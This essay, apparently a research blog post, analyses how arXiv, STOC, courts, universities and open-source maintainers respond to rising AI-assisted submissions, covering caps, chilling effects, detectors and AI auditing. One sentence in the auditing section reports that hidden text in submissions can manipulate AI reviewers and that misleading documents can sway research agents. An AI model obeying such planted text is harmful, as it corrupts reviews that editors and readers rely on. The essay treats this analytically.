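Gault quotes Dietterich as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Many of these papers are thin, and some authors split one study into several papers. Gault also reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, similar to a referral in hiring. Previously, an academic email address was enough.

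闻乐 (2026), writing in Chinese for the technology outlet QbitAI, reports the practical rules from arXiv's announcement. These rules differ from NIH's because the two institutions are short of different things.

| | NIH | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Six applications a year | Two papers a month, across all subjects |
| Whose allowance a submission uses | Every principal investigator's | Only the person who submits it |
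| When it counts | Once it passes the administrative check and goes to reviewers | Once it enters moderation, even if moderators reject it |
| When it doesn't count | If it fails that check | If the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it |

arXiv's moderators spend their time deciding whether to accept a paper, so a rejected paper has already cost them as much as an accepted one. NIH's scarce resource is expert review, which begins later.

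arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit (the third row of the earlier table). This isn't necessarily abuse, since a team with eight finished papers has done the work. But a paper mill could do the same with its many names, if it can get them endorsed.

A cap also applies equally to fabricated and sound papers. 闻乐 recalls that Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human-computer interaction, used the AI tool Prism to write up an experiment that never happened, which took 54 seconds. Anybody could submit two such papers a month and stay within the limit. Preventing this requires checks and penalties such as arXiv's one-year suspension.

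### A record month after the cap

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which raises the question of whether the cap has failed.

The cap probably did not remove a large share of submissions. If it had cut a fifth of them, as in the first row of the table, people would have been trying to submit about 52,700 papers in October, 31% more than arXiv received in September. Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month since 2024, so a jump of that size is very unlikely. Either few people had been submitting more than two papers a month, or the people who had been doing so got co-authors to submit for them.

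Smaller effects can't be seen in one month of data. If the cap cut submissions by 3%, people would have submitted about 43,500 papers without it, nearly 8% more than in September, which is high but not implausible. arXiv has set records in October before, so some of the rise may be seasonal. October also has one more day than September, though both months had 22 weekdays. Some authors may have held papers they finished in September until the new month, and others may not have heard about the rule until arXiv refused their third paper. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors couldn't rush papers out beforehand and inflate September's figure.

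The total number of papers may also be the wrong measure. Suppose that in the first row of the table, papers from the 1,000 most prolific people take moderators 30 minutes each because they are so often doubtful, and all other papers take five. The 40,000 papers would then take 7,500 hours. The cap would remove a fifth of the papers but more than half of the work, leaving 3,500 hours. Even if the difference in time were smaller, the number of papers could keep rising while moderators' work fell. A better test would be whether support tickets drop below the almost 9,000 recorded in September, and whether papers spend less time on hold.

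Papers are easy to miscount, which is another reason to wait. A reported doubling of physics papers on arXiv largely disappeared when the blogger sgnoohc (2026) searched by original date instead of the date of the latest version. Searching by latest version would count a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 as new. arXiv's own monthly totals count new submissions, so they don't have this flaw.

The growth also differs widely between subjects. 闻乐 reports that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. In a post titled *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, paulgp found that machine learning papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Growth in economics had sped up, but by much less than a flood would imply. Machine learning and cs.AI overlap heavily, so some of the sixfold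 rise may come from authors labelling their work differently.

### Who loses from the monthly limit

arXiv applies the same submission limit to an economist whose field saw no surge in papers as to someone in cs.AI. It could have limited only the crowded categories, but people would then have filed their papers under neighbouring ones, and moderators there would have had to send them back.

Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, defends researchers who are both fast and honest. With AI tools, automated laboratories and software that runs analyses overnight, a person can get from one question to a result and on to the next within days. Avasthi accepts that arXiv's volunteer moderators are under real strain, but objects that arXiv has set how much science it will accept by how much time they have, not by how much science people are doing. Avasthi had Claude organise the post from a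 list of grievances, then argued with the draft, and says so at the top.

Avasthi is right that the cap has nothing to do with the quality of the work it delays. But arXiv's moderators have limited time, and without a cap the short-run result is a queue. If they can handle 32,000 papers a month and 40,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 8,000 a month, and after four months everyone waits about a month, including the 20,000 people who sent one paper each. A cap moves the wait to the people who send the most, who also have other papers already out. As a temporary measure, that seems fairer to me than making everyone wait, though it gives arXiv less reason to hurry with better tools, because few people are still waiting and the queue is no longer visible.

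The limit is hardest on people who work alone. A team of five can submit ten papers a month between them, but a solo researcher with three finished papers has to hold one back. Newcomers are worse off still, because they know less about what moderators accept and a rejection uses up half the month's allowance. arXiv advises authors to plan ahead and makes no exception for conference deadlines, so someone with three papers due in the same week has to find a co-author to submit the third.

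arXiv could soften this without giving up the cap. It already has a record of which submitters' papers moderators accepted without difficulty, and it could give those people a third or fourth place each month. It could also stop counting a rejection against a first-time submitter, which would cost moderators little because new authors rarely have several papers waiting.

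## How suspicion changes what honest people do

When a cap on submissions holds back honest work, the researcher whose third paper has to wait knows why. Checks and penalties can also hold back honest work, even when no one refuses it, because some honest people avoid legitimate activity for fear of suspicion or punishment. This is called a chilling effect.

The term "chilling effect" comes from US free speech law. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), a case about Louisiana officials' threats to prosecute a civil rights organisation, the Supreme Court reasoned that a prosecution could chill free speech whether or not it succeeded. An earlier case, *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), is closer to default distrust. California gave veterans a property tax exemption only if they declared that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force, and it left them to prove that they qualified. The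 Court ruled against California, reasoning that people who have to prove their conduct lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than people whose guilt the state has to prove, and so will give up some lawful speech.

A rule that deters fabricators works as intended, but it does hidden harm if it also deters people whose work is sound. The harm depends partly on how many people the institution checks. In the earlier example, the penalty was $20,000 and the check wrongly condemned 1% of honest submissions. If the institution checks everyone, each honest submitter faces an expected loss of $200, and someone whose submission is worth only $150 to them won't submit it. If it checks a random 5.6%, which was enough to deter a deliberate fabricator, the expected loss falls to about $11.

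But people act on the risk they think they face. An author who has read about wrongful accusations and thinks one honest person in ten fails the check will see universal checking as a $2,000 risk, whatever the true error rate.

If checks discourage honest people from submitting work, fabrication has to be more common before checking everything is worthwhile. Suppose universal checking discourages 2% of honest submitters, and each piece of work they hold back would have been worth $3,000 to them and their readers. That adds $60 per honest submission to the cost of checking. The share of submissions that must be fabricated for universal checking to break even then rises from about 1.5% to about 2.8%, before counting any fabrications that the checks deter.

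### A game about distrust

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld looked for a slightly different hidden cost in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, an "agent" starts with 120 points and chooses how many to give to a "principal", who receives two points for each one given. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Falk and Kosfeld tested three minimums, each with a different group of people.

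| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when the principal imposed it | Average gift when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The minimum of 5 forced selfish agents to give 5 points instead of none, yet the average gift fell by half because the more generous agents cut their gifts sharply. A minimum of 20 raised the selfish agents' gifts enough to nearly offset those cuts. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

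Other economists have had mixed success in repeating this. *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) failed to reproduce Falk and Kosfeld's result with a minimum of 10. In 2012 the same pair and Katrin Schmelz reported four more repetitions. Agents mostly reacted badly to control, but usually not badly enough to cancel its benefit. Control also worked better when people played over the internet than in a laboratory, and in another variant the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players. The bad reaction is probably real, but its size depends on the setting.

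In a field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, economists paid 693 American workers $1 each to extract information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, after a first round with no controls. They told some workers that anyone who marked more than eight photographs as unreadable would lose the payment. Only two really were unreadable, so the limit did not restrict careful workers, and careless ones could evade it by typing nonsense. Workers under the limit got 5.5% fewer photographs right than they otherwise would have. Those who had spent more time on the first round got 8.7% fewer right, while the others did no worse. On the hardest third of the photographs, the drop was 20.5%.

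That resembles a poorly aimed rule about AI, which dishonest people can evade and conscientious people resent. But the agents in these experiments were giving something away or working harder than their pay required, so they could show their annoyance by giving less. A litigant wants to win and an author wants to publish, so neither is likely to write a worse document to spite the judge or the editor. The laboratory result applies better to the unpaid work that institutions depend on. Peer reviewers can stop volunteering, and authors can stop tidying the data and code they share beyond what a journal requires.

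Litigants and authors are more likely to hold back out of fear than resentment, and the evidence on fear is newer and patchier.

### Doing without AI help

The best experiment on how suspicion changes behavior concerns the risk of looking incompetent rather than dishonest. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. Feedback from a human resources evaluator would influence whether they got more work. When the evaluator could see how much workers relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job measurably worse. The employer had supplied the AI, so using it broke no rules. An earlier online experiment by Almog (2025) found the same pattern even when other people's opinions of the participants did not affect their pay.

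People have some reason to worry about how they look when they use AI at work. In experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll, people both expected and received worse ratings for using it, according to the abstract reproduced by MindBlog (2025).

Sorting images is a narrow task, and the size of the loss would depend on how good the AI was. Workers would have done better to ignore poor recommendations. Still, Almog's result is direct evidence that people will give up useful, permitted help because they are being watched.

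The best evidence on fear of accusations comes from students. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, with sponsorship from Kortext, which sells learning software. Of these students, 95% reported using AI in some form and 94% for assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, 2026). The survey also found that fear of being accused of cheating put 42% off using AI (The Star, *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests*, 2026).

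If 94% of students use AI for assessed work and 42% feel put off using it, at least 36% must do both. Fear therefore seems to affect how much students use AI, or for what, more than whether they use it at all. The survey can't show whether they gave up uses that universities meant to discourage, such as pasting in generated paragraphs, or uses they did not mean to discourage, such as asking a chatbot to explain a difficult reading. The share who include AI-generated text in assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, so fear has not stopped that practice from growing.

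Students who hold back from using AI may miss practice they value. In HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 68% of students said AI skills were essential, but only 48% felt their teachers were helping them develop these skills.

Other sources measure worry but not behaviour. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026) reports a survey in which 75% of students who used AI felt at least some stress about false flags. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that students brought up detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%). Many of the students had not been accused but worried that they might be. People who post about detectors are presumably more worried than those who don't. Some of the worried students say they don't use AI for their writing. One, in a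 HEPI survey comment quoted by The Decoder, described "constant worry" about detection despite never having written an assignment with AI.

### Writing worse on purpose

Some Chinese universities have given students a reason to write badly. Many now require that a detector attribute no more than 20% of an undergraduate thesis to AI, according to Huxiu's *大学生论文AI率检测* (2026), and they typically offer only two free checks. Xu Qin first paid for a private check, which scored her thesis at 56%. The detector marked quotations from six of the twelve people she interviewed, along with nearly every "first", "second" and "third". A broadcasting student scored 36.5%, although he had typed the flagged sections himself, including his questionnaire.

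Students told Huxiu that they added filler words, chopped up sentences and put in grammatical mistakes because orderly, correct prose was more likely to fail AI detection than muddled prose. One graduate cut the AI score of a friend's 60,000-character thesis from 27.5% to 3.4%, but another rewrote a classmate's thesis by hand and saw its score rise from 99% to 99.6%. Xu spent more than 200 yuan, about four or five days' living costs, and professional rewriters charge 20 to 35 yuan per thousand characters. Students in technical subjects had less trouble because the detectors can't read drawings, formulas or code. Some computing students who had used AI to organise their material scored only about 5%.

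These cases come from a journalist, and some of the students may have used more AI than they admitted. The cases can't show how many people damage their own writing, but they do show how it happens. The rule sets a maximum score, and the student can't tell which sentences raised it, so all they can do is change the prose until the score falls. Students who wrote every word themselves go through the same process as students who copied from a chatbot, and the honest students end up with worse theses.

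When nothing is at stake, people who expect suspicion may not bother to change how they write. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that a detector would analyse the result. The two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the average was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others.

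Tabach then showed pairs of pieces to 251 judges, who picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand experiments, but the calculation treats the 1,999 judgements as independent, although they all concern the same 41 texts. One or two writers with a natural style could account for the gap. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on the writing, and the warning carried no penalty.

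Plagiarism software has a better record as a deterrent. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which the plagiarism rate fell from 21% to 2% after the school introduced the software along with penalties, and another at the University of Botswana in which the rate fell from 20.5% to 16.2%. Students know how to avoid copying, but hardly anyone knows how to keep their writing from sounding like a machine's. A rule against an act people can recognise, such as citing a case without looking it up, should therefore deter more misconduct and discourage fewer honest people than a rule about how a text reads.

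### Avoiding co-authors and not submitting

Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists now avoid co-authors, although arXiv's one-year suspension gives them a reason to. Suppose a paper has four other authors, and each has a 1% chance of slipping in an invented reference. If arXiv catches one affected paper in five and a suspension costs the equivalent of $20,000, the fifth author's expected loss is about $160. Checking the references takes about $100 worth of time, and leftover chatbot remarks are even easier to spot, so a sensible co-author would check the paper rather than leave the project.

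The incentive to avoid people is stronger when co-authors can't check each other's work. ICML rejected papers because one author had used AI in a review that the others may never have seen. Joint liability for invented data would create a similar problem, because a statistician can't watch a partner's laboratory in another country. The safest response would be to work only with people one already knows, which would hurt newcomers. Invented references are rarer in larger teams, and if that is because more readers catch more mistakes, it would hurt the literature too.

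There is equally little evidence that suspicion stops people from submitting at all. arXiv's monthly submissions reached a record in October 2026, five months after it announced the suspension, which rules out a mass departure of authors. But submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month, so the loss of one honest author in fifty would not show in the total.

### Who holds back most

Second-language writers can't easily tell how to avoid suspicion. Before chatbots, a scientist who was unsure of their English could pay a professional to edit a manuscript, and nobody objected. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers and on the versions that native speakers at an editing service had corrected. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. The same edits raised the AI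 score on some detectors and lowered it on others.

A detector that flags everything is useless, and the best commercial tools do much better. But authors seldom know which detector a journal uses, so they can't tell whether paying for an editor will make their paper more or less likely to be flagged. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, an editing company, which has an interest in showing that edited text is treated unfairly.

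In the FE News survey, 81% of international students felt stress about being falsely flagged, compared with 74% of domestic students. The two groups may differ more in what they lose by avoiding AI. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT seemed to help judges recognise experts from countries where English is not a main language. A scientist from one of those countries who avoids it loses more than a colleague who already writes fluent English.

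The same formal penalties harm newcomers more than established researchers. A professor with a hundred papers can withstand a year's suspension from arXiv, but a doctoral student who needs one visible paper for a job application may be suspended during the only year in which it would have helped. Newcomers also have no track record to weigh against a doubtful reference, and they now need an endorsement to submit to arXiv at all.

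Suspicion of newcomers has some basis, since Zhao and colleagues found that authors whose papers contained invented references had published less than comparable researchers. But honest newcomers who stay away because of the rules never build the record that would clear them. The institution then sees mainly the newcomers who were not discouraged, some of them careless, and has little chance to learn that it was too suspicious.

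Self-represented litigants often have no good alternative to AI. Someone owed $4,000 won't hire a lawyer for $5,000. They can use a chatbot, write the argument alone or drop the claim. An author who distrusts one journal's rules can send the paper to another, but a litigant usually has one court and a deadline. Self-represented litigants also know less than lawyers about what the court will punish, and a warning that mentions only sanctions may persuade a careful person to give up a sound claim.

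Litigants are sometimes better off without a chatbot, because they can also lose a claim by citing a case it invented. Courts therefore have good reason to warn people without lawyers, who account for most of the US decisions in Charlotin's database. A warning that also explains how to look up a case, as the one from Canada's Social Security Tribunal does, should put off fewer of them. No study seems to have followed self-represented litigants to see whether warnings make them check their citations, write without help or stay away from court.

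### What honest people lose when nobody checks

Unchecked fabrication also hurts honest people. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply to a fund that can award 100 grants. Fifty of them invent preliminary results and win 20% of the time, so they take ten grants and leave 90 for the 950 honest applicants. The fund then introduces checks that stop 90% of the fabricated proposals but also deter 2% of the honest applicants. The five remaining fabricators win one grant, and the 931 honest people who still apply share the other 99. An honest applicant's chance of success rises from 9.5% to 10.6%.

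Honest applicants as a group gain nine grants, so it would be wrong to judge the checks only by the people they frightened off. Each of the 19 who stayed away lost a nearly one-in-ten chance of a grant, while the other honest applicants gained about one percentage point each. If the 19 were mostly newcomers, or had the most unusual ideas, the fund lost something too. The trade-off looks much worse if fabrication is rare. With five fabricators instead of fifty, the checks would win back less than one grant for honest applicants and could still frighten off about 20 people.

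Students can lose in a similar way. The Decoder reports that some students in the HEPI survey worry about fairness. A student who writes an essay alone and gets a lower mark than someone who pasted in an AI-written one is also harmed by what the university chose to presume.

### Counting work that nobody sent

Papers that honest people withhold for fear of suspicion are harder to trace than wrongful accusations, which leave a file that an ombudsman or a court can read. A decision not to submit leaves no record, and the author may never mention it. Asking people whether fear held them back doesn't show how many honest people were deterred, because those who would have cheated can also say yes.

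A journal could tell how far a new rule deters fabricators and how far it discourages honest authors by auditing a random sample of submissions before and after the rule. Suppose it receives 1,000 papers a year, and the audit finds that 5% are fabricated, which leaves 950 sound ones. After the rule, it receives 900 papers and the audit finds that 1% are fabricated, which leaves 891 sound ones. Submissions fell by 100, of which 41 were fabricated and 59 were sound. The audit has to be equally thorough both times, and the journal needs to compare its results with those of similar journals without the rule, because AI is raising submissions everywhere.

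A single journal receives too few papers to detect a modest effect. Its yearly total varies by about 30 through chance alone, which would hide the loss of 20 sound papers, the 2% loss that nearly doubled the threshold for checking. A publisher with 100 similar journals could detect it by introducing the rule in half of them, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. The publisher would also need to look for the missing papers elsewhere, since a paper that moved to another journal is a smaller loss than one that nobody will read.

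A journal or court with online filing could run an easier test by adding a notice to its submission form. Each person would be randomly shown either a request to confirm that they have looked up every reference or a warning that software will scan for AI. The system already records who starts a submission and who abandons it at that page. If first-time authors abandoned the form more often after seeing the warning, the journal could write to them and ask what became of the work.

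## Which presumptions can last as AI improves

Measuring how many honest people a rule deters can take a year or more, and by then the rule may have stopped working. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that tools against AI misuse have a "short useful lifetime".

Four tests help show whether a rule will last. A rule passes the capacity test if the same staff could still run it after submissions doubled. It passes the fairness test if it rarely harms people whose work is sound, and the deterrence test if people who fabricate, or who don't bother to check, can expect to lose by it. It passes the durability test if it would still pass the other three if submitters and checkers both had much better AI. AI-text detectors, for example, do badly on durability. Those that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on older models missed nearly everything that one new model had rewritten.

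Nobody knows what the next models will do. Crude fabrication is already becoming rarer and easier to catch, but subtle errors, the volume of submissions and work that its authors don't understand are becoming harder to handle.

### Fewer inventions, more to check

Models invent references because they guess when they don't know, and some now guess much less than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on the factual questions it can't answer correctly. In its October 2026 report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the company put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that knows 80 of 100 requested facts would invent about 12 answers at a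 59% rate and about one at 4%.

Two of the strongest models still guess at least half the time, and better models won't necessarily stop guessing. But a model with a search tool has less need to guess, and a program can look up a reference for a fraction of a cent. Charlotin's count of court decisions about invented citations has started to fall. Retraction Watch's weekly news round-up, *Weekend reads* (2026), suggested in its 28 November headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The large audits of scientific papers can't confirm this yet, because they stop in early 2026, when the rate of invented references was still rising.

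Papers written entirely by AI can have many problems besides faulty references. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and several US national laboratories assessed 135 such papers and found integrity defects in 114. None met all the criteria that scientists had set. The AI agents worked on their own, so the result doesn't apply to scientists who use AI and check its work.

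The volume of AI-assisted work is growing even where the quality is high. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew three the next day, which is a very low error rate, though readers have had little time to find more errors. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to receive only about 800 papers a year, so OpenAI released nearly a year's worth of STOC submissions in a day.

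Some of this work appears before anyone understands it. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the field, spent less than a month studying the proof with several leading colleagues and GPT-6 Astra before giving talks on it. Few results get that much attention from leading experts, and many authors now submit proofs that nobody has studied so closely.

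### What happened to cURL's bug reports

Open-source maintainers have already been through both changes. In 2025, only about 5% of the security reports sent to cURL, the data-transfer program, were valid. According to AISLE, a security company that sells AI scanning, the project then closed its rewards programme, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries over seven years.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads cURL, wrote on his blog that the invented reports practically stopped from spring 2026. By late May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), more than one security report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the quality was "way higher than ever before". Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used projects, described the same shift. Stenberg attributes it mainly to better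 tools. Ending the rewards may have helped too, since a careless report could no longer earn money, but that wouldn't explain why other projects saw the same change.

Good reports took more of the maintainers' time than bad ones. Stenberg only has to reject an invented bug, but for a real one has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and write a public advisory. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, as many as the rewards programme had found in seven years. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

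In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) recalls immediate relief and almost no drawbacks, though he says nobody can yet be sure attackers gained nothing. Since 26 October, people have had to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and the team handles only the serious ones privately. Attackers therefore have slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws. The team has also become stricter about which bugs it counts as vulnerabilities.

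People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He refuses because the reported flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed. He would also have had to ignore all the hundreds of reports from recent months, since each involved AI to some extent. In October the project moved a release up by a few weeks because one report had revealed a serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that the team had rated high.

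The reports are less reliable about how serious a bug is. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that cURL had joined sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one proposed a patch that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which one was real.

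cURL's presumption thus changed twice in a year. The maintainers had good reason to expect that a report was worthless in 2025, and now they have good reason to expect that it describes something real. Neither expectation spares them from reading it.

### The case for letting AI check everything

Better AI could also help institutions if they used it to check work. Kaurov, a doctoral researcher, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes predict in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* that an audit of the entire scientific literature is coming. They expect it to find some outright fraud and far more routine errors.

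*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors, some made by changing the text and some by deleting part of it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. Running one model three times found no additional errors, but different models missed different errors, and all the systems together caught 93. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. At that price, checking all 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would have cost about $12,000.

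Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Citation errors were harder to catch. In astrophysics, a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies with no planted errors.

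Ma, by contrast, argues that better AI alone would not restore the balance between producing and checking work. Some of the evidence for this is dated, but the argument also rests on how people write papers. Authors know which evidence supports which claim and which assumptions each step needs, but they leave much of this out of the paper. Every reader then has to reconstruct it, and neither a human nor an AI can easily check what the author never wrote down.

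Litvak's results support Ma on this. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. One paper, for example, no longer said whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer would have asked, but no system did. Models also cannot check patient records that the authors never sent.

The second weakness is that checking leaves work for people. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. An editor who spent three minutes on each would need about two and a half hours per paper. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong. If a tenth were, an editor would have to sort out about five false alarms per paper, among dozens of accurate but minor points. So the 30-cent check would also take hours of an editor's time unless the institution used it only for errors that software can confirm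 by itself.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) surveys more tests of this kind. An AI agent and human auditors agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. Another agent tried to redo calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised serious doubts about roughly 40% of them. Agents that reviewed 72 student projects were good at finding faults in code and data but missed problems of interpretation.

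If an audit of all published research raised concerns, most of them minor, about two-fifths of it, the public might well conclude that science in general is untrustworthy. Kaurov and Oreskes think a government watchdog could run the audit, but so could an anti-science group or a company that wants to discredit research. They urge scientists to run it first and to be more modest about what ordinary research achieves.

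Someone who wants to cheat can also run the checker. If a fabricated paper has a 10% chance of passing a public checker, a forger who keeps generating new versions will need ten attempts on average, which costs about $3 at 30 cents a check. According to the survey, text hidden in a submission can also manipulate an AI review, and a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half of the tested cases. Ananya (2026), writing in *Science News*, also calls such tools surprisingly easy to fool.

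Ma and the optimists are probably right about different errors. AI will make it easy to check everything that a document contains or that a database can confirm, especially when authors are careless and not trying to hide anything. It will help much less with data invented by a forger who has tested the paper against the same checks in advance. An institution would do best to keep part of its check secret or to ask for something outside the document, such as the original records.

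### Penalties, random audits and reputations

Three older regimes rely less on software than on what submitters stand to lose. Trust backed by penalties is the cheapest. The institution accepts whatever arrives and punishes fabrications that outsiders find, as courts did for decades. Doubling submissions adds almost no cost, and the regime rarely harms honest people. In the earlier example, fabricating saved $1,000 and the penalty was $20,000, so the chance of punishment must be at least 5% to make cheating unprofitable. Publishers had retracted, or attached a formal warning to, only a quarter of the papers that Shivantha and colleagues reported to them. If a quarter of reports led to punishment, outsiders would have to report about one fabricated paper in five to reach 5%.

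Accountability for errors works less well as AI improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. An opposing lawyer notices a cited case that doesn't exist, but both that lawyer and the person who signed the brief may miss a subtle misreading of a real one. Accountability is also weak against people who submit under throwaway identities, because they have no reputation to lose.

Random audits let an institution handle more submissions with the same staff. One with staff for 2,000 checks a year can check every submission only if it receives no more than 2,000. If it checks a random 6%, it can handle about 33,000. If it wrongly condemns 1% of the honest submissions it checks, it would then condemn about one in 1,700 honest submissions overall.

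Auditing 6% of submissions deters a deliberate cheat only if auditors can usually prove a fabrication, and the example assumed that they succeed 90% of the time. If fabrications became so convincing that auditors could prove only 30%, the institution would have to audit about 17% of submissions, and its staff could handle only about 12,000 submissions. If auditors could prove fewer than 5%, even auditing every submission would not deter a cheat. Auditors should therefore ask for things that are hard to fake on short notice, such as raw records and the names of people who can confirm them. Audits also can't deter errors that an author had no practical way to find.

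Some institutions decide whom to trust by a person's record, but a clean record shows less than people tend to assume. Someone who fabricates in one paper out of ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 audits in a row, even if the audits never miss. It would take about 200 clean audits to rule out a fabrication rate above 1.5%, the rate at which checking everything became worthwhile in the example. arXiv typically lifts the remaining restrictions on a suspended author after three peer-reviewed papers, but someone who fabricates in one paper out of ten has a 73% chance of producing three sound papers in a row.

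A track record supports trust mainly because its owner would hate to lose it. An endorsement, such as a hiring referral, works for the same reason, since the endorser's reputation is at stake. Both scale easily as the volume of work grows, but they disadvantage newcomers. They also become less reliable as AI makes it easier to build a record of sound but trivial work. Someone could spend a few years building such a record in order to exploit it once. Auditing people with good records less often, but never stopping entirely, would limit the damage.

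### Asking authors to explain their work

The theory conference STOC allows authors to use AI but asks them to show that they understand the result. *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organisers of STOC 2027, says that AI has made it much easier to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, received 50% and 66% more papers than a year earlier, and submissions to the AI conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

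The 99-member programme committee voted for a set of experimental rules:

- Nobody may appear as an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors' names are on the papers, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors therefore have reason to send finished work, and reviewers can use AI without leaking anything confidential.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
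- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they have to disclose how.

STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the paper's contents. It excuses reviewers from searching a badly written paper for its main ideas and lets the committee reject such a paper without a full review.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. A listed author must be visible and do the talking, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers needn't watch the video but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers don't expect polish and won't publish the videos.

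Spence's theory of signals helps to explain why a video might work: it takes less effort from an author who understands the proof. That author can prepare a talk in an afternoon, while someone who only has an AI-written proof must first learn it, which may take weeks. The gap is shrinking as AI gets better at teaching, but a person who learns the proof from a chatbot well enough to explain it has done what STOC wanted. However, an author can read out a script without understanding it, and viewers can't question a recording. Employers have already met candidates who use deepfake video and hidden AI prompts in live interviews. In-person questioning is harder to cheat, but STOC has it only at the conference, after it has accepted the paper.

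Honest authors need some time to follow the rules. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, spends about half a week on a good conference video, according to *The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026). If every submission took that long, authors would spend about 16 years of work in total, although most will surely settle for something simpler. People who speak poorly in public or in English could have a sound paper rejected because of a weak talk. Authors can ask for an exception, but they have to justify it. Reviewers may also favour names they recognise, though anonymous review would make this harder.

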